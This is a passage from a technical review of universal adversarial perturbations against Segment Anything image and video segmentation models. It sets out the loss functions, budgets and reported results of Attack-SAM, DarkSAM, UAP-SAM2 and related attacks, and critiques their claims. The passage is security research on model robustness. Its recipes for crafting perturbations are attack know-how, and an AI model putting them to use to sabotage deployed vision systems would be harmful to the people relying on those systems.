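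Han and colleagues probably kept the sign steps of *Attack-SAM*. If so, their one-image steps would have suffered from this cancellation, and Croce and Hein's batches of ten would have reduced it. Batches are also usual in this field. Metzen and colleagues averaged over all their street scenes, and *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) computes its patterns for classifiers with plain mini-batch gradient descent on a small set of images.

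The other difference is how much of the image the loss covers. The feature distance covers all 64 by 64 positions of every image, wherever the user clicks. A mask loss for a single click depends mainly on the region around that click, as the cross-prompt results in *Attack-SAM* suggest. If both the image and the click change at every step, one step might work on the lower left of the picture and the next on the centre, and each can undo some of the other's progress.

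Neither Han and colleagues nor Croce and Hein varied these two factors separately, so it is uncertain how much each one matters. Targeting masks rather than features can't by itself make an attack fail, because DarkSAM also targets masks and reduced SAM's score to 0.14 per cent.

### Treating the perturbation as an image

Han and colleagues took a different approach. They reasoned that because a universal perturbation is the same for all images, they could treat it as an input in its own right, feed it to the encoder alone, and examine its features. Their method shapes those features without using the masks of the training images.

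The attack's objective comes from contrastive learning, a way of training networks without labels. The objective compares an anchor with a positive example, which should have similar features, and with several negative examples, which should not. Normally the anchor is an image, the positive is an altered copy of it, and training changes the network. The attack keeps the network fixed and changes the anchor instead.

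The anchor is the perturbation $\delta$ by itself. The positive is the perturbation with a natural image added, $\delta+x$, and the negatives are other natural images $x_1,\dots,x_K$. Write $q$, $k_+$ and $k_i$ for the encoder's features of these three kinds of input, each scaled to length 1. The product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The attack minimises

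$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{(q\cdot k_i\,-\,q\cdot k_+)/\tau}\Big).$$

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of picking the positive from all $K+1$ candidates when the choice is based on similarity to the anchor. The temperature $\tau$, which Han and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect that probability. With 100 negatives and all similarities equal, the probability is 1 in 101 and the loss is about 4.6. If the positive has a similarity of 0.87 and each negative 0.34, the averages they measured for their finished perturbation, the probability is about two thirds and the loss is 0.4. Because the encoder never changes, they computed the negatives' features once and stored them.

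The loss thus rewards a perturbation whose features stay the same when a photograph is added to it. An attacker produces the same sum by adding the perturbation to a photograph. If the encoder still outputs the perturbation's features for that sum, the decoder has little of the photograph left to segment.

The choice of positive largely determined how strong the attack was. Han and colleagues tried five ways of altering the perturbation. The scores are again mIoU between SAM's clean and attacked masks on the 100 test images, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

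| How the positive differs from the perturbation | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Cropped and resized | 85.11 |
| Uniform noise added | 81.14 |
| Part cut out | 75.48 |
| Colour shifted | 61.64 |
| Natural image added | 15.01 |

Cropping is the standard alteration in contrastive learning, but here it produced a perturbation barely more harmful than random noise. Han and colleagues explain that an attacker adds the perturbation to an image pixel by pixel and never crops or moves it, so stability under cropping doesn't help. They connect the better score for colour shifts with the smoothness of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values. Colour shifts are smooth too, unlike uniform noise. Adding real photographs to the perturbation matches the attack exactly. Raising the weight on the added photograph from 1 to 1.2 lowered the mIoU a little further, to 14.21 per cent.

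Using more negatives also strengthened the attack, lowering the mIoU from 38.91 per cent with one negative to 19.88 with ten and 15.01 with 100. Han and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the negatives. Judging by the formula, the size of the loss may also matter. At similarities of 0.87 and 0.34, the loss with a single negative is already about 0.005, so optimisation can reduce it very little. With 100 negatives, the loss is still 0.4 and continues to push the perturbation's features away from those of photographs. The effect of temperature is consistent with this explanation. Values below 0.1, at which the loss approaches zero sooner, made the attack much weaker, with an mIoU of up to 64.61 per cent, while values above 0.1 made little difference.

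All of these scores are averages over the same 100 images. An IoU lies between 0 and 100 per cent, so its standard deviation can be at most 50 points and the standard error of each average at most 5. The gap between 15.01 and 61.64 is therefore far too large to be chance, though the small difference between using 50 negatives (15.92) and 100 (15.01) may well be. The images also come from SA-1B, on which SAM was trained, so the scores do not show how the perturbation performs on kinds of image that SAM has not seen.

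### What the features of an attacked image resemble

Han and colleagues then compared the encoder's features for several pairs of inputs.

| Pair | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The perturbation, and the perturbation with an image added | 0.87 |
| Two random images | 0.55 |
| An image, and the same image with the perturbation added | 0.40 |
| The perturbation, and a random image | 0.34 |

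An image and its attacked version look almost identical to a person, but the encoder's features for them are less similar than its features for two photographs picked at random.

It helps to ask why two random photographs should score as high as 0.55 in the first place. Suppose that the features of every photograph consist of a part $c$ that all photographs share and an individual part $r$ that is unrelated from one photograph to the next, and that the lengths of both are about the same for all of them. The cosine similarity of two photographs is then

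$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2+\|r\|^2},$$

and a value of 0.55 means that the shared part makes up 55 per cent of the squared length. On this simple picture, 0.55 is what remains when two images have nothing individual in common. An attacked image falls below even that level, so the perturbation must have disturbed the shared part too. Han and colleagues interpret their negatives in this way: by pushing the perturbation away from many photographs at once, the loss steers it towards directions that partly cancel the features common to all of them.

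The two lowest similarities in the table differ by only 0.06. The perturbation alone has a similarity of 0.34 to a random photograph, while a photograph with the perturbation added has a similarity of 0.40 to its original, even though the perturbation changes each value by at most ten steps.

The loss directly rewards high similarity between the perturbation and its sum with an image, and low similarity between the perturbation and other images, so the values of 0.87 and 0.34 mainly confirm that the optimisation worked. The value of 0.40 is more informative because no term in the loss compares an attacked image with its original. A cosine over all features is still a crude summary, since the decoder could in principle recover an object's outline from a small part of the features that has little effect on the cosine. The evidence that it mostly fails to do so is the mIoU of 15.01 per cent.

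Han and colleagues take the similarities as a sign that the perturbation carries strong features of its own rather than exploiting weak spots in each image. Earlier work on classifiers had developed this idea into a general theory of universal perturbations. Han and colleagues' measurements fit the idea, but they come from a perturbation designed to have such features. Croce and Hein used a loss that was not designed to produce them, but did not report cosine similarities for their perturbation.

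### Clicks, boxes and phrases

An attack that uses no prompt should harm the masks for every prompt, though not necessarily in the same way. Croce and Hein tested their image-specific perturbations with many prompts. Giving SAM up to four clicks on the object and four on the background generally failed to restore the correct mask, especially at 8/255. With boxes, SAM often returned a nearly empty mask, the part of the box outside the object, or a shape that extended past the edge of the box. Only boxes enclosing the entire image held up better. SAM normally segments the background when given such a box, and the attack could not completely erase that mask.

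They also attacked SEEM, a segmentation model from another group that accepts the name of an object as a prompt. The same loss, applied to SEEM's encoder at 1/255, noticeably damaged the masks for all the names they tried. The tests with boxes, multiple clicks and names are unscored examples, so they show that the damage spreads to other prompts but not how evenly.

Han and colleagues' universal perturbation usually shrank the mask to a small area near the clicked point when the prompt was a click, but when the prompt was a box, the mask grew beyond the object and its border blurred. Han and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that the perturbation makes the scores inside and outside the object similar. The mask would then depend on the prompt alone, which implies a small region for a click and most of the box for a box. Their 15.01 per cent figure is for clicks only.

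Attacking the shared encoder is less effective when SAM runs it more than once per image. SAM has an optional mode that cuts the image into overlapping crops, encodes each separately and combines the masks. In this mode, Croce and Hein's perturbations, computed for the whole image, sometimes left several objects intact, most often small ones. They suspect that all parts of a perturbation contribute jointly to the distortion, so one part alone has less effect. When they computed 80 per cent of the attack's steps on random crops, it did more damage in crop mode and was only slightly weaker in normal mode.

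Later attacks still targeted the encoder but often used prompts as well. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines a loss on SAM 2's masks for randomly placed prompts with a contrastive loss on its encoder features. Using different pairs from Han and colleagues, the contrastive loss pushes the features of the attacked video frame away from those of altered copies of the clean frame and towards those of frames from other videos. *Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on SAM designed to transfer between types of prompt.

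SAM 3 made phrases a regular kind of prompt. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) describes the transfer of earlier attacks between prompts as limited. Its attack searches for the prompts that are hardest to defeat and computes the perturbation against them. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) targets the model's decision about whether a concept is present, and reports outperforming every attack it was compared with.

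Even so, a part of SAM 3 that receives information from the prompt can be a shared target. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) compared the features SAM 3 stores in its memory of a video when a user marks the same object with different types of prompt. The encoded prompts formed clearly separate clusters, but the memory features had similarities of 0.98 to 1.00 across prompt types. A universal perturbation computed with one type of prompt also worked with the others.

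## Attacking the masks and the image's texture

The encoder attacks distort the features, which makes the decoder fail. DarkSAM instead computes its pattern from the decoder's mask scores. Its second objective is to change the image's fine texture while leaving coarse shapes alone. Zhou and colleagues based this objective on an earlier finding that SAM relies more on texture than on shape.

### Texture against outline

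In *Understanding Segment Anything Model*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2023) made images in which texture and outline indicate different objects. For the texture, they filled a bear-shaped region with one fine pattern, such as stripes, and the area around it with another, such as a checkerboard. Both patterns are so fine that no clear colour contrast marks the bear's border. For the outline, they drew the contour of a cat, with the same content inside and outside. They then blended the two pictures and asked SAM for a mask.

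SAM mostly returned the textured region. In one example, a person easily recognises a bird by its outline, but SAM segmented an airplane-shaped patch of texture, with traces of the bird where the two overlapped. Zhang and colleagues also tested each cue alone on a picture of a cat. The texture gave a mask almost as good as the one from the original photograph, and the outline gave a worse one.

This evidence is a handful of pictures without scores, and "texture rather than shape" may be the wrong description of it, because the textured patch also has a shape. SAM picked a region whose whole area differs from its surroundings rather than a thin line drawn across a uniform pattern, which seems reasonable for a model trained to separate regions. The pictures provide little evidence about whether SAM needs the fine texture inside an ordinary object.

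Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2025), in *TextureSAM*, argue the opposite, that training on objects biases SAM and SAM 2 towards shape. They observed that SAM 2 breaks up areas of uniform texture into many small segments. Fine-tuning it on ADE20K photographs whose objects they had repainted with unrelated textures raised its mIoU against annotated texture regions by about 20 points on natural images and 18 on synthetic ones. They repeat the shape-bias claim in *Decoupling Shape and Texture in SAM-2 via Controlled Texture Replacement* (2026). *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) found that both shape and texture matter for other segmentation networks.

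The two results can both be true, since a model may follow the border between two textures and still split a stone wall into its stones. But together they make the claim that SAM is biased towards texture a weak basis for an attack.

### A target without labels

SAM's masks have no class labels, so DarkSAM uses the sign of each pixel's score as a label. It pushes the scores of object pixels below zero and those of background pixels above zero.

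Which pixels count as object depends on prompts that the attacker doesn't know. DarkSAM therefore gives SAM ten random prompts for each training image, either all points or all boxes, and merges the ten masks into one region, $M$. This region should contain most of what a user might select. The two parts of the mask loss are

$$J_{\text{obj}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\big(s_{ij}(x+\delta)+\tau\big)^2,\qquad J_{\text{bg}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(i,j)\notin M}\big(s_{ij}(x+\delta)-\tau\big)^2,$$

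where $s_{ij}$ is SAM's score at location $(i,j)$ for these prompts, $m$ is the number of locations, and $\tau$ is 1. The attack minimises the sum of both. An object pixel with a score of 8 contributes $9^2=81$, and a background pixel at −10 contributes $11^2=121$.

Unlike the loss in *Attack-SAM*, this one has no cut-off. An object pixel scoring −5 is already out of the mask, yet it still adds 16 to the loss, which pulls its score back up towards −1. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless saw little difference when they varied $\tau$ from 1 to 1,000. At 1,000, the squared error is almost a straight line over the range of ordinary scores, so it pushes all object pixels down and all background pixels up about equally hard. The direction of the push seems to matter much more than the exact target.

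The example masks are nearly empty, whereas SAM would return everything except the object if the background half of the objective fully succeeded. So the object's scores fall below zero, but most background scores apparently never rise above it. Zhou and colleagues intend the background term mainly to interfere with SAM by making it treat the background as a meaningful object and so identify the real one less reliably.

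The attack grew stronger as the number of prompts per image rose from one to ten, then weaker as it rose to 100. Zhou and colleagues suspect that too many points add redundant information to the merged mask. Another possibility is that 100 points cover almost the whole picture, including walls and sky, and leave little background for the second term.

They call the attack "prompt-free", which is true only in that it needs no knowledge of the users' prompts. Unlike Croce and Hein's attack, it uses prompts during optimisation, and the choice between points and boxes changes the result considerably.

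DarkSAM also helps explain why Han and colleagues' first attempt with masks fell short. The more likely cause is that a loss for one click covers too little of the picture, whereas DarkSAM's loss covers every location at every step. Cancellation between steps is less likely, because DarkSAM also uses a single image per step and still works. However, its published algorithm doesn't specify the step rule, and sign steps would cancel most.

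### The texture term

DarkSAM separates texture from shape with a discrete wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse part and three kinds of detail. The Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, does this in blocks of two by two pixels. If a block has the values $a$ and $b$ on top and $c$ and $d$ below, its coarse part is the mean, $(a+b+c+d)/4$. Its diagonal detail is $(a-b-c+d)/4$, which measures how much the block resembles a checkerboard. DarkSAM does not use the other two kinds of detail, which measure horizontal and vertical differences.

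Let $\text{low}(x)$ be the image rebuilt from the coarse part alone, $\text{high}(x)$ the image rebuilt from the diagonal detail alone, and $d$ the mean squared difference between two images. The full objective is then to minimise

$$J=J_{\text{obj}}+J_{\text{bg}}+\lambda\Big[d\big(\text{low}(x),\,\text{low}(x+\delta)\big)-\mu\, d\big(\text{high}(x),\,\text{high}(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\mu=0.01$. The first difference is a penalty for changing coarse shapes, and the second, with its minus sign, is a reward for changing fine texture. Brightening a whole block by ten steps incurs the penalty and earns no reward. Adding a checkerboard of +10 and −10 does the reverse.

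The wavelet transform is linear, so $\text{low}(x+\delta)=\text{low}(x)+\text{low}(\delta)$, and the same holds for $\text{high}$. The image therefore cancels out of both differences. Apart from small effects where values hit pure black or white, the bracket depends only on $\delta$:

$$\lambda\Big[d\big(0,\,\text{low}(\delta)\big)-\mu\, d\big(0,\,\text{high}(\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The term favours grainy noise over smooth noise. It depends on neither SAM nor the texture of any photograph, so it doesn't find and destroy the textures SAM relies on.

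The preference is also very weak. The published algorithm keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so the budget of 10/255 is about 0.04. With the Haar wavelet, neither squared difference can then exceed about 0.0015. After weighting, the penalty adds at most 0.00015 to the loss and the reward subtracts at most 0.0000015. The mask loss starts far higher, perhaps near 100 if typical scores resemble the two in the example above.

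Comparing the gradients that drive the optimisation leads to the same conclusion as comparing the sizes of the losses. For an input with $N$ values, the reward contributes a gradient of at most $2\lambda\mu\varepsilon/N$ to each. Suppose the finished pattern lowers the mask loss by only 1. On the straight path from no perturbation to that pattern, the mask loss must then have an average gradient of at least $1/(N\varepsilon)$ per value, which is over 300,000 times as large. The penalty for smooth noise has a hundred times the weight of the reward, but its gradient is still more than 3,000 times smaller than this average.

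Zhou and colleagues nevertheless report that every term is needed. When they removed terms from the attack on ADE20K, no reduced version matched the full one. They also report that the frequency terms helped patterns work on datasets other than the one used to compute them. They do not quantify these gains in the text. Unless the code scales the terms differently from the formulas, one would expect the texture reward to add very little and the mask loss to account for nearly all of the attack's effect. Croce and Hein's universal perturbation, which has no texture term, also supports this expectation.

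### One hundred images against two thousand

Zhou and colleagues tested SAM, HQ-SAM (a variant that produces finer masks) and PerSAM (a variant that a user can personalise with one example), all with ViT-B, the smallest of SAM's standard encoders. They used ADE20K, Cityscapes, SA-1B and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with annotated objects. From each dataset they took 100 images to compute a pattern and 2,000 to test it. Every pattern had a budget of 10/255. They computed separate patterns for each model and each of the two prompt types, which gives 96 combinations of model, prompt, surrogate dataset and test dataset. On average, the mIoU against the datasets' reference masks fell by more than 60 points.

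The table shows SAM's mIoU. Each cell gives the value for one click, then the value for one box. Each pattern was tested with the same type of prompt used to compute it.

| Surrogate dataset | ADE20K | COCO | Cityscapes | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 65.39 / 74.59 | 62.79 / 79.00 | 50.70 / 64.60 | 77.21 / 89.41 |
| ADE20K | 0.43 / 4.87 | 3.21 / 10.74 | 0.02 / 1.64 | 5.81 / 14.81 |
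| COCO | 0.42 / 1.51 | 1.16 / 2.97 | 0.76 / 1.96 | 2.46 / 9.22 |
| Cityscapes | 10.54 / 17.39 | 22.23 / 26.43 | 0.07 / 0.33 | 22.11 / 16.10 |
| SA-1B | 0.24 / 16.81 | 0.91 / 27.38 | 0.04 / 9.19 | 0.14 / 5.19 |

With clicks as prompts, the COCO pattern leaves SAM at 2.46 per cent or less on all four datasets. The Cityscapes pattern works almost perfectly on street scenes but leaves 22.23 per cent on COCO. The gap is larger on MobileSAM, where the Cityscapes pattern leaves 41.47 per cent on SA-1B and the COCO pattern leaves 0.74 per cent. These values are hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' statement that the choice of surrogate dataset has "a minor impact". Still, in their appendix they advise attackers to choose a varied dataset and attribute the weaker results of Cityscapes to its narrow range.

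Variety can't be the whole explanation. SA-1B is highly varied, and SAM was trained on it, yet with box prompts the pattern made from SA-1B left SAM at 27.38 per cent on COCO, slightly higher than the pattern made from street scenes did. The reason is unclear. The random choice of 100 images seems unlikely to explain it, since repeating the attack on ADE20K with eight random seeds gave stable results, although the team did not repeat that check on SA-1B.

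DarkSAM's near-zero scores come from ViT-B, the smallest SAM encoder, and the attack is weaker on a larger one. With the mid-sized ViT-L, a pattern from SA-1B lowered SAM's mIoU with clicks on SA-1B by 48.03 points, compared with 77.07 for ViT-B. On ADE20K, a pattern from the same dataset lowered it by 43.51 points instead of 64.96. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to ViT-L's more complex network.

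A smaller budget also reduces the damage, but not by much at first. At 6/255, mIoU with clicks on ADE20K still fell by more than 45 points on average.

### Clicks and boxes

Averaged over the table, the attacks leave SAM with 4.4 per cent mIoU when the prompt is a click and 10.4 per cent when it is a box. Zhou and colleagues conclude that boxes are more robust. Boxes would look less robust by the paper's "attack success rate", the fall in mIoU, which is larger on average with boxes (66.5 points) than with clicks (59.6) because boxes start from a higher clean score. On Cityscapes, the attack removes nearly all of SAM's mIoU with clicks, but the "success rate" is only about 50 per cent, which makes the dataset look like the hardest to attack. *DarkLLM* (2026), which uses a large language model to turn instructions into attacks, also calls boxes more robust after tests on SAM, HQ-SAM and SAM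 2. But it cites their higher clean scores, which are not evidence of resistance to an attack.

Box prompts should resist attack to some extent, because a box already gives the decoder much of the answer. An elliptical object covers $\pi/4$, or 79 per cent, of the box drawn tightly around it, so a decoder that ignored the image and filled the box would score 79 per cent on that object. A decoder without useful features has no such fallback when the prompt is a click. To defeat a box, the attacker has to make the decoder reject the region that the user has marked.

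This may also be why patterns computed with clicks transfer poorly to boxes. They lowered SAM's mIoU with boxes by 37.2 points on average, to almost 40 per cent. The smallest drop was 10.94 points, to 68 per cent, for a Cityscapes pattern tested on COCO. Patterns computed with boxes transferred much better to clicks, lowering mIoU by 54.6 points on average, to less than 10 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that boxes supply more complete information about each object.

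The claim that one DarkSAM pattern defeats SAM under any form of prompt is therefore too strong for patterns computed with clicks alone. An attacker can easily overcome this limitation by computing the pattern with both clicks and boxes. When Zhou and colleagues used five of each per image instead of ten prompts of one type, SAM scored less than 2 per cent with clicks and about 7 per cent or less with boxes. In the examples they show, giving SAM several clicks on the same object did not restore the mask.

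### The competing attacks

DarkSAM looks far more effective than earlier methods. Zhou and colleagues adapted five older attacks to SAM, including *Attack-SAM*, SegPGD (an attack on conventional segmentation networks) and the original algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. With surrogate and test images from the same dataset, the best of these lowered the mIoU by 13.20 points, and none lowered it by more than 3.46 points with box prompts. DarkSAM lowered it by 50.63 to 84.22 points in the same comparison.

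The older attacks could probably have performed better. Several of them need class labels, so their performance on SAM depends heavily on the loss that replaces the labels. Zhou and colleagues say only that they converted the attacks to a universal form and kept the other settings the same as DarkSAM's, which would weaken an attack that needs large batches or a different step size. The instructions for their public code cover DarkSAM's own attack and test but not the adapted versions, so an outsider cannot easily check this.

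The comparison lacks a random-noise control, which would have been useful. In Han and colleagues' test on SA-1B images, noise within the same budget lowered SAM's mIoU against its own clean masks by 13.03 points. Because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, noise with this effect could lower the score against any other reference masks by up to 13.03 points. The adapted attacks lowered it by 4.08 to 10.04 points on SA-1B with clicks, so some or all of them may have had no more effect than unoptimised noise. Han and colleagues' own universal version of *Attack-SAM* changed SAM's masks about three times as much as noise did.

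Zhou and colleagues also leave the encoder attacks out of their comparison, though they cite those by Croce and Hein and by Han and colleagues as concurrent work. On ADE20K with clicks, Croce and Hein's universal perturbation lowered the mIoU of the largest SAM by 48.62 points at 8/255. DarkSAM lowered that of the mid-sized SAM by 43.51 points with a larger budget of 10/255. The encoders, test images and clicks differ, so these results don't establish which method is stronger. But the encoder attack does well enough that DarkSAM's lead over the five adapted attacks is a poor guide to how it compares with the best alternatives.

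DarkSAM has since become a weak baseline. Zhou and colleagues found that it left three SAM 2 variants with more than half of their mask overlap, and *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* reports that it did little damage to SAM 3.

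## Attacking SAM 2 through its memory of earlier frames

DarkSAM and the encoder attacks target still images. SAM 2 also segments video, where its decoder uses information from earlier frames as well as the current one. An attacker who distorts one frame therefore controls only part of what the decoder receives.

### How SAM 2 follows an object

The user typically marks the object in the first frame only, and SAM 2 must find it in every later frame. Ravi and colleagues replaced SAM's image encoder with Hiera, a hierarchical network that represents a frame at several resolutions. Hiera processes each frame once, without reference to the others.

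After SAM 2 segments a frame, a small network shrinks the mask, adds it to the frame's features, and stores the result in a memory bank. According to *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024), the bank always keeps the first frame with the user's mask. It also holds six recent frames, and each new frame replaces the oldest of the six.

An operation called memory attention then combines the next frame's features $F$ with the stored memories $B$. In simplified form it computes

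$$A = F + \mathrm{softmax}(FB^{\top})\,B.$$

For each position in the current frame, SAM 2 compares the features there with those stored at every position in memory. It then averages the memories, giving the most weight to the best matches, and adds that average to the original features to get $A$. The decoder predicts the mask from $A$ and some finer features that bypass the memory.

SAM 2's memory could help it withstand an attack that adds noise only to the current frame, because the memory still supplies clean information about the object. But if SAM 2 stores distorted features or a wrong mask, the error can carry over to later frames.

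### DarkSAM's weak result on SAM 2

In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou and colleagues tested DarkSAM on two video datasets, YouTube-VOS and MOSE, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. It lowered SAM's average mIoU by 98.25 per cent relative to the clean score, but SAM 2's by only 22.26 per cent. If the team computed the perturbations on SAM, the smaller drop shows only that they transfer poorly to SAM 2, but if the team recomputed them on SAM 2, DarkSAM's method is less effective there even with full access to the weights.

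The paper doesn't specify whether the perturbation was computed on SAM or recomputed on SAM 2. It presents the experiment as a test of whether attacks on SAM transfer directly to SAM 2, which suggests the former, but the scores are slightly stronger evidence for the latter. In a later comparison, Zhou and colleagues recomputed DarkSAM on SAM2-T, the smallest SAM 2. With clicks, this left an mIoU against the annotations of 67.51 per cent on YouTube-VOS and 51.96 on MOSE, or 59.7 on average. If 59.7 follows a fall of 22.26 per cent, the clean score was 76.8, which is consistent with the paper's average clean score for SAM 2 of above 76. The match could be a coincidence, because the paper's average covers six datasets.

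The later comparison matters more than the original experiment because it shows that recomputing DarkSAM on SAM 2 does not make it a strong attack. Poor transfer therefore can't fully explain why DarkSAM does badly on SAM 2. The settings may also have contributed, because Zhou and colleagues ran every older attack with the optimisation settings of their new method.

### First frame, middle frame, every frame

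Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in three small experiments. In the first, they computed a DarkSAM pattern on a video's first frame and added it to all the later frames. SAM 2 still segmented well, even at 32/255. They attribute this to guidance from the stored prompt and to SAM 2's generally greater robustness. However, a pattern computed on one image often fails on others, so the test is weak evidence about the prompt's role. They also note that patterns that fail on the first frame usually fail on later ones. The memory is still empty on the first frame, so it cannot explain why the attack fails there.

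Next they added noise to a single frame in the middle of a video, and SAM 2 again segmented it well. When they also perturbed the preceding frames, the memory bank filled with distorted features and the mask for the current frame became clearly worse. Finally, they added a universal perturbation to consecutive frames. The current frame's features became progressively less similar to those of the neighbouring and first frames, which they call an avalanche effect. They conclude that an attack on SAM 2 should distort every frame and break the agreement between frames.

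The middle-frame evidence consists of example pictures, but it fits the mechanism that one bad frame among several clean memories does limited harm. An attack on one frame can still be strong. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) perturbed only the first frame of each video, with a budget of 4/255. They measured J&F, the average of mask overlap and boundary accuracy against the annotations. Over four datasets, their attack lowered the score of SAM2.1-L, the largest model in an improved release of SAM 2, from 87.15 to 19.56. An attack from 2023 lowered the score to 24.52 under the same conditions.

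When Gebremedhin and colleagues instead added the same perturbation to every frame of a video, at 8/255, SAM 2 still scored 50.97. Changing only one frame, by half as much, did more damage. This is probably because a perturbation made for a single frame can exploit that frame's details, and because the memory bank never discards the first frame. These perturbations are specific to each video, so they are not universal, but they show that memory can preserve damage as well as repair it.

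### The three parts of UAP-SAM2

Zhou and colleagues' own attack, UAP-SAM2, computes one pattern for all frames and videos. It divides each training frame into regions and places one random prompt in each, to keep the pattern from depending on particular prompts. They tried between 8 and 512 regions and found 256 most effective.

The first part of the attack aims to make SAM 2 confuse object and background. Its loss closely resembles DarkSAM's mask loss, but uses cross-entropy instead of squared error. The paper's text describes the second half of this loss as keeping background pixels in the background, but the formula raises their scores towards the object side, as DarkSAM does.

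The second and third parts act only on the encoder's features. Let $\phi$ be the encoder, $\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \delta$ the attacked frame, $e_i$ the average features of several randomly altered copies of the clean frame, and $x_k$ frames from other videos. The attack minimises

$$J_{\text{shift}}=\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(\tilde{x}_i),\,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(\tilde{x}_i),\,\phi(x_k))/\tau}},\qquad J_{\text{mem}}=\cos\big(\phi(\tilde{x}_{i+1}),\,\phi(\tilde{x}_i)\big).$$

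The shift term moves the attacked frame's features away from their clean content and towards that of unrelated videos. The memory term makes consecutive attacked frames look different to the encoder, so that the stored features no longer match the current ones. (The signs here follow the paper's description. As printed, its formulas would have the opposite effect on the features if the attack minimised their sum.)

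The memory term is computed without running the memory itself, relying instead on the fact that the bank stores encoder features. It also conflicts with how Han and colleagues' perturbation works on SAM. In their attack, the features of an attacked image have a cosine similarity of 0.87 to those of the perturbation alone. If two attacked frames are both that similar to the same pattern, their similarity to each other is at least $2\times0.87^2-1\approx0.51$. A pattern that imposes its own features on every frame therefore makes the frames' features similar, whereas the memory term rewards differences between them. Zhou and colleagues report that removing any part of UAP-SAM2 weakens the attack, but they show how much only in a chart.

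### What the attack leaves

Zhou and colleagues tested UAP-SAM2 on three small models at 10/255, using 15-frame video clips and single frames from the same datasets as still images. The table gives the mIoU against the annotations under attack. The first value in each cell is for a pattern computed with click prompts, and the second is for one computed with box prompts. They tested both patterns with click prompts.

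| | SAM2-T | SAM2-S | SAM2.1-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS, video | 37.03 / 45.17 | 36.26 / 28.39 | 42.47 / 41.06 |
| DAVIS, video | 42.47 / 49.03 | 40.85 / 38.28 | 52.08 / 48.47 |
| MOSE, video | 33.67 / 49.13 | 37.03 / 34.38 | 52.46 / 49.66 |
| YouTube-VOS, stills | 27.54 / 52.07 | 28.36 / 27.19 | 21.89 / 42.36 |
| DAVIS, stills | 48.45 / 44.51 | 47.20 / 37.32 | 46.47 / 45.83 |
| MOSE, stills | 50.13 / 61.63 | 52.22 / 40.28 | 49.16 / 52.03 |

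The clean average across the six rows is above 76 per cent. The paper gives each dataset's clean score only in a chart, but the score for DAVIS videos can be calculated from the text. Zhou and colleagues report that UAP-SAM2 lowered the mIoU on DAVIS by 45.79 points and a version with separate perturbations lowered it by 54.77. Adding each drop to the matching average score left across the three models gives a clean score of 90.92, so UAP-SAM2 removes about half of it. DarkSAM, recomputed on SAM2-T, leaves 57.00 on the same dataset and so removes more than a third. This makes SAM 2 look less resistant than the 22.26 per cent figure suggests.

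A clean score of 90.92 from a single click is surprisingly high. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* follows Zhou and colleagues in counting only frames on which the unattacked model scores above 30 per cent. Excluding the lower-scoring frames would raise the clean average.

Patterns computed with clicks were stronger on SAM2-T and those computed with boxes were stronger on SAM2-S, so neither prompt type is clearly better for the attacker. Zhou and colleagues say that the attack is consistently stronger on video than on still images, which they take as evidence that it disrupts the agreement between frames. The table gives this little support, since the average remaining score is 42.1 per cent for video and 43.0 per cent for stills, and with click patterns on SAM2.1-T the attack is stronger on stills.

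On SAM2-T, UAP-SAM2 beat all seven older attacks on every video dataset. With click patterns on YouTube-VOS, it lowered the score to 37.03 per cent, compared with 42.59 for the closest competitor. Its lead was less consistent on stills. With click patterns on DAVIS it was ahead by only 0.11 points, and with box patterns on MOSE two older attacks did more damage.

Zhou and colleagues also applied patterns from SAM2-T to SAM2Long, a variant for long videos, and report that the patterns remained effective, though the scores appear only in a figure. SAM2Long changes how SAM 2 manages its memories without retraining the network. If the encoder is the same, the pattern distorts the same features, so the experiment mainly tests whether better memory management can compensate. Better management appears to help a little. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*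 applied its own method to both models on DAVIS, which lowered J&F from about 89 to 15.9 for SAM2Long and 12.1 for the corresponding SAM 2.

### Damaged but not disabled

Of the 36 scores in the table, 24 lie between 30 and 50 per cent. DarkSAM left SAM with less than 1 per cent on some datasets, so SAM 2 does better against this attack than SAM did against DarkSAM. But each score is an average, so 45 per cent on DAVIS could mean that every mask is poor, or that half are nearly perfect and the other half empty.

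These scores also do not measure how much SAM 2 can withstand. Zhou and colleagues' version with separate perturbations, at 8/255, left an average score of 47.0 per cent on video, higher than the universal pattern left at 10/255. In Croce and Hein's test on SAM, image-specific perturbations needed to be only about a quarter as large as universal ones to do the same damage. The difference between 8/255 and 10/255 seems too small to reverse that advantage, so Zhou and colleagues probably stopped optimising the separate perturbations far from the worst case.

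Stronger evidence comes from the universal attack in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, which targets the memory directly. SAM 2 builds the memory from the scores underlying the mask, so even when the mask is empty, the memory can contain a faint trace of the object, and SAM 2 may recover the object a few frames later. The attack therefore makes the first frame's memory closer to the one that an entirely empty mask would produce. For later frames, it flattens the combined features $A$ until no location stands out.

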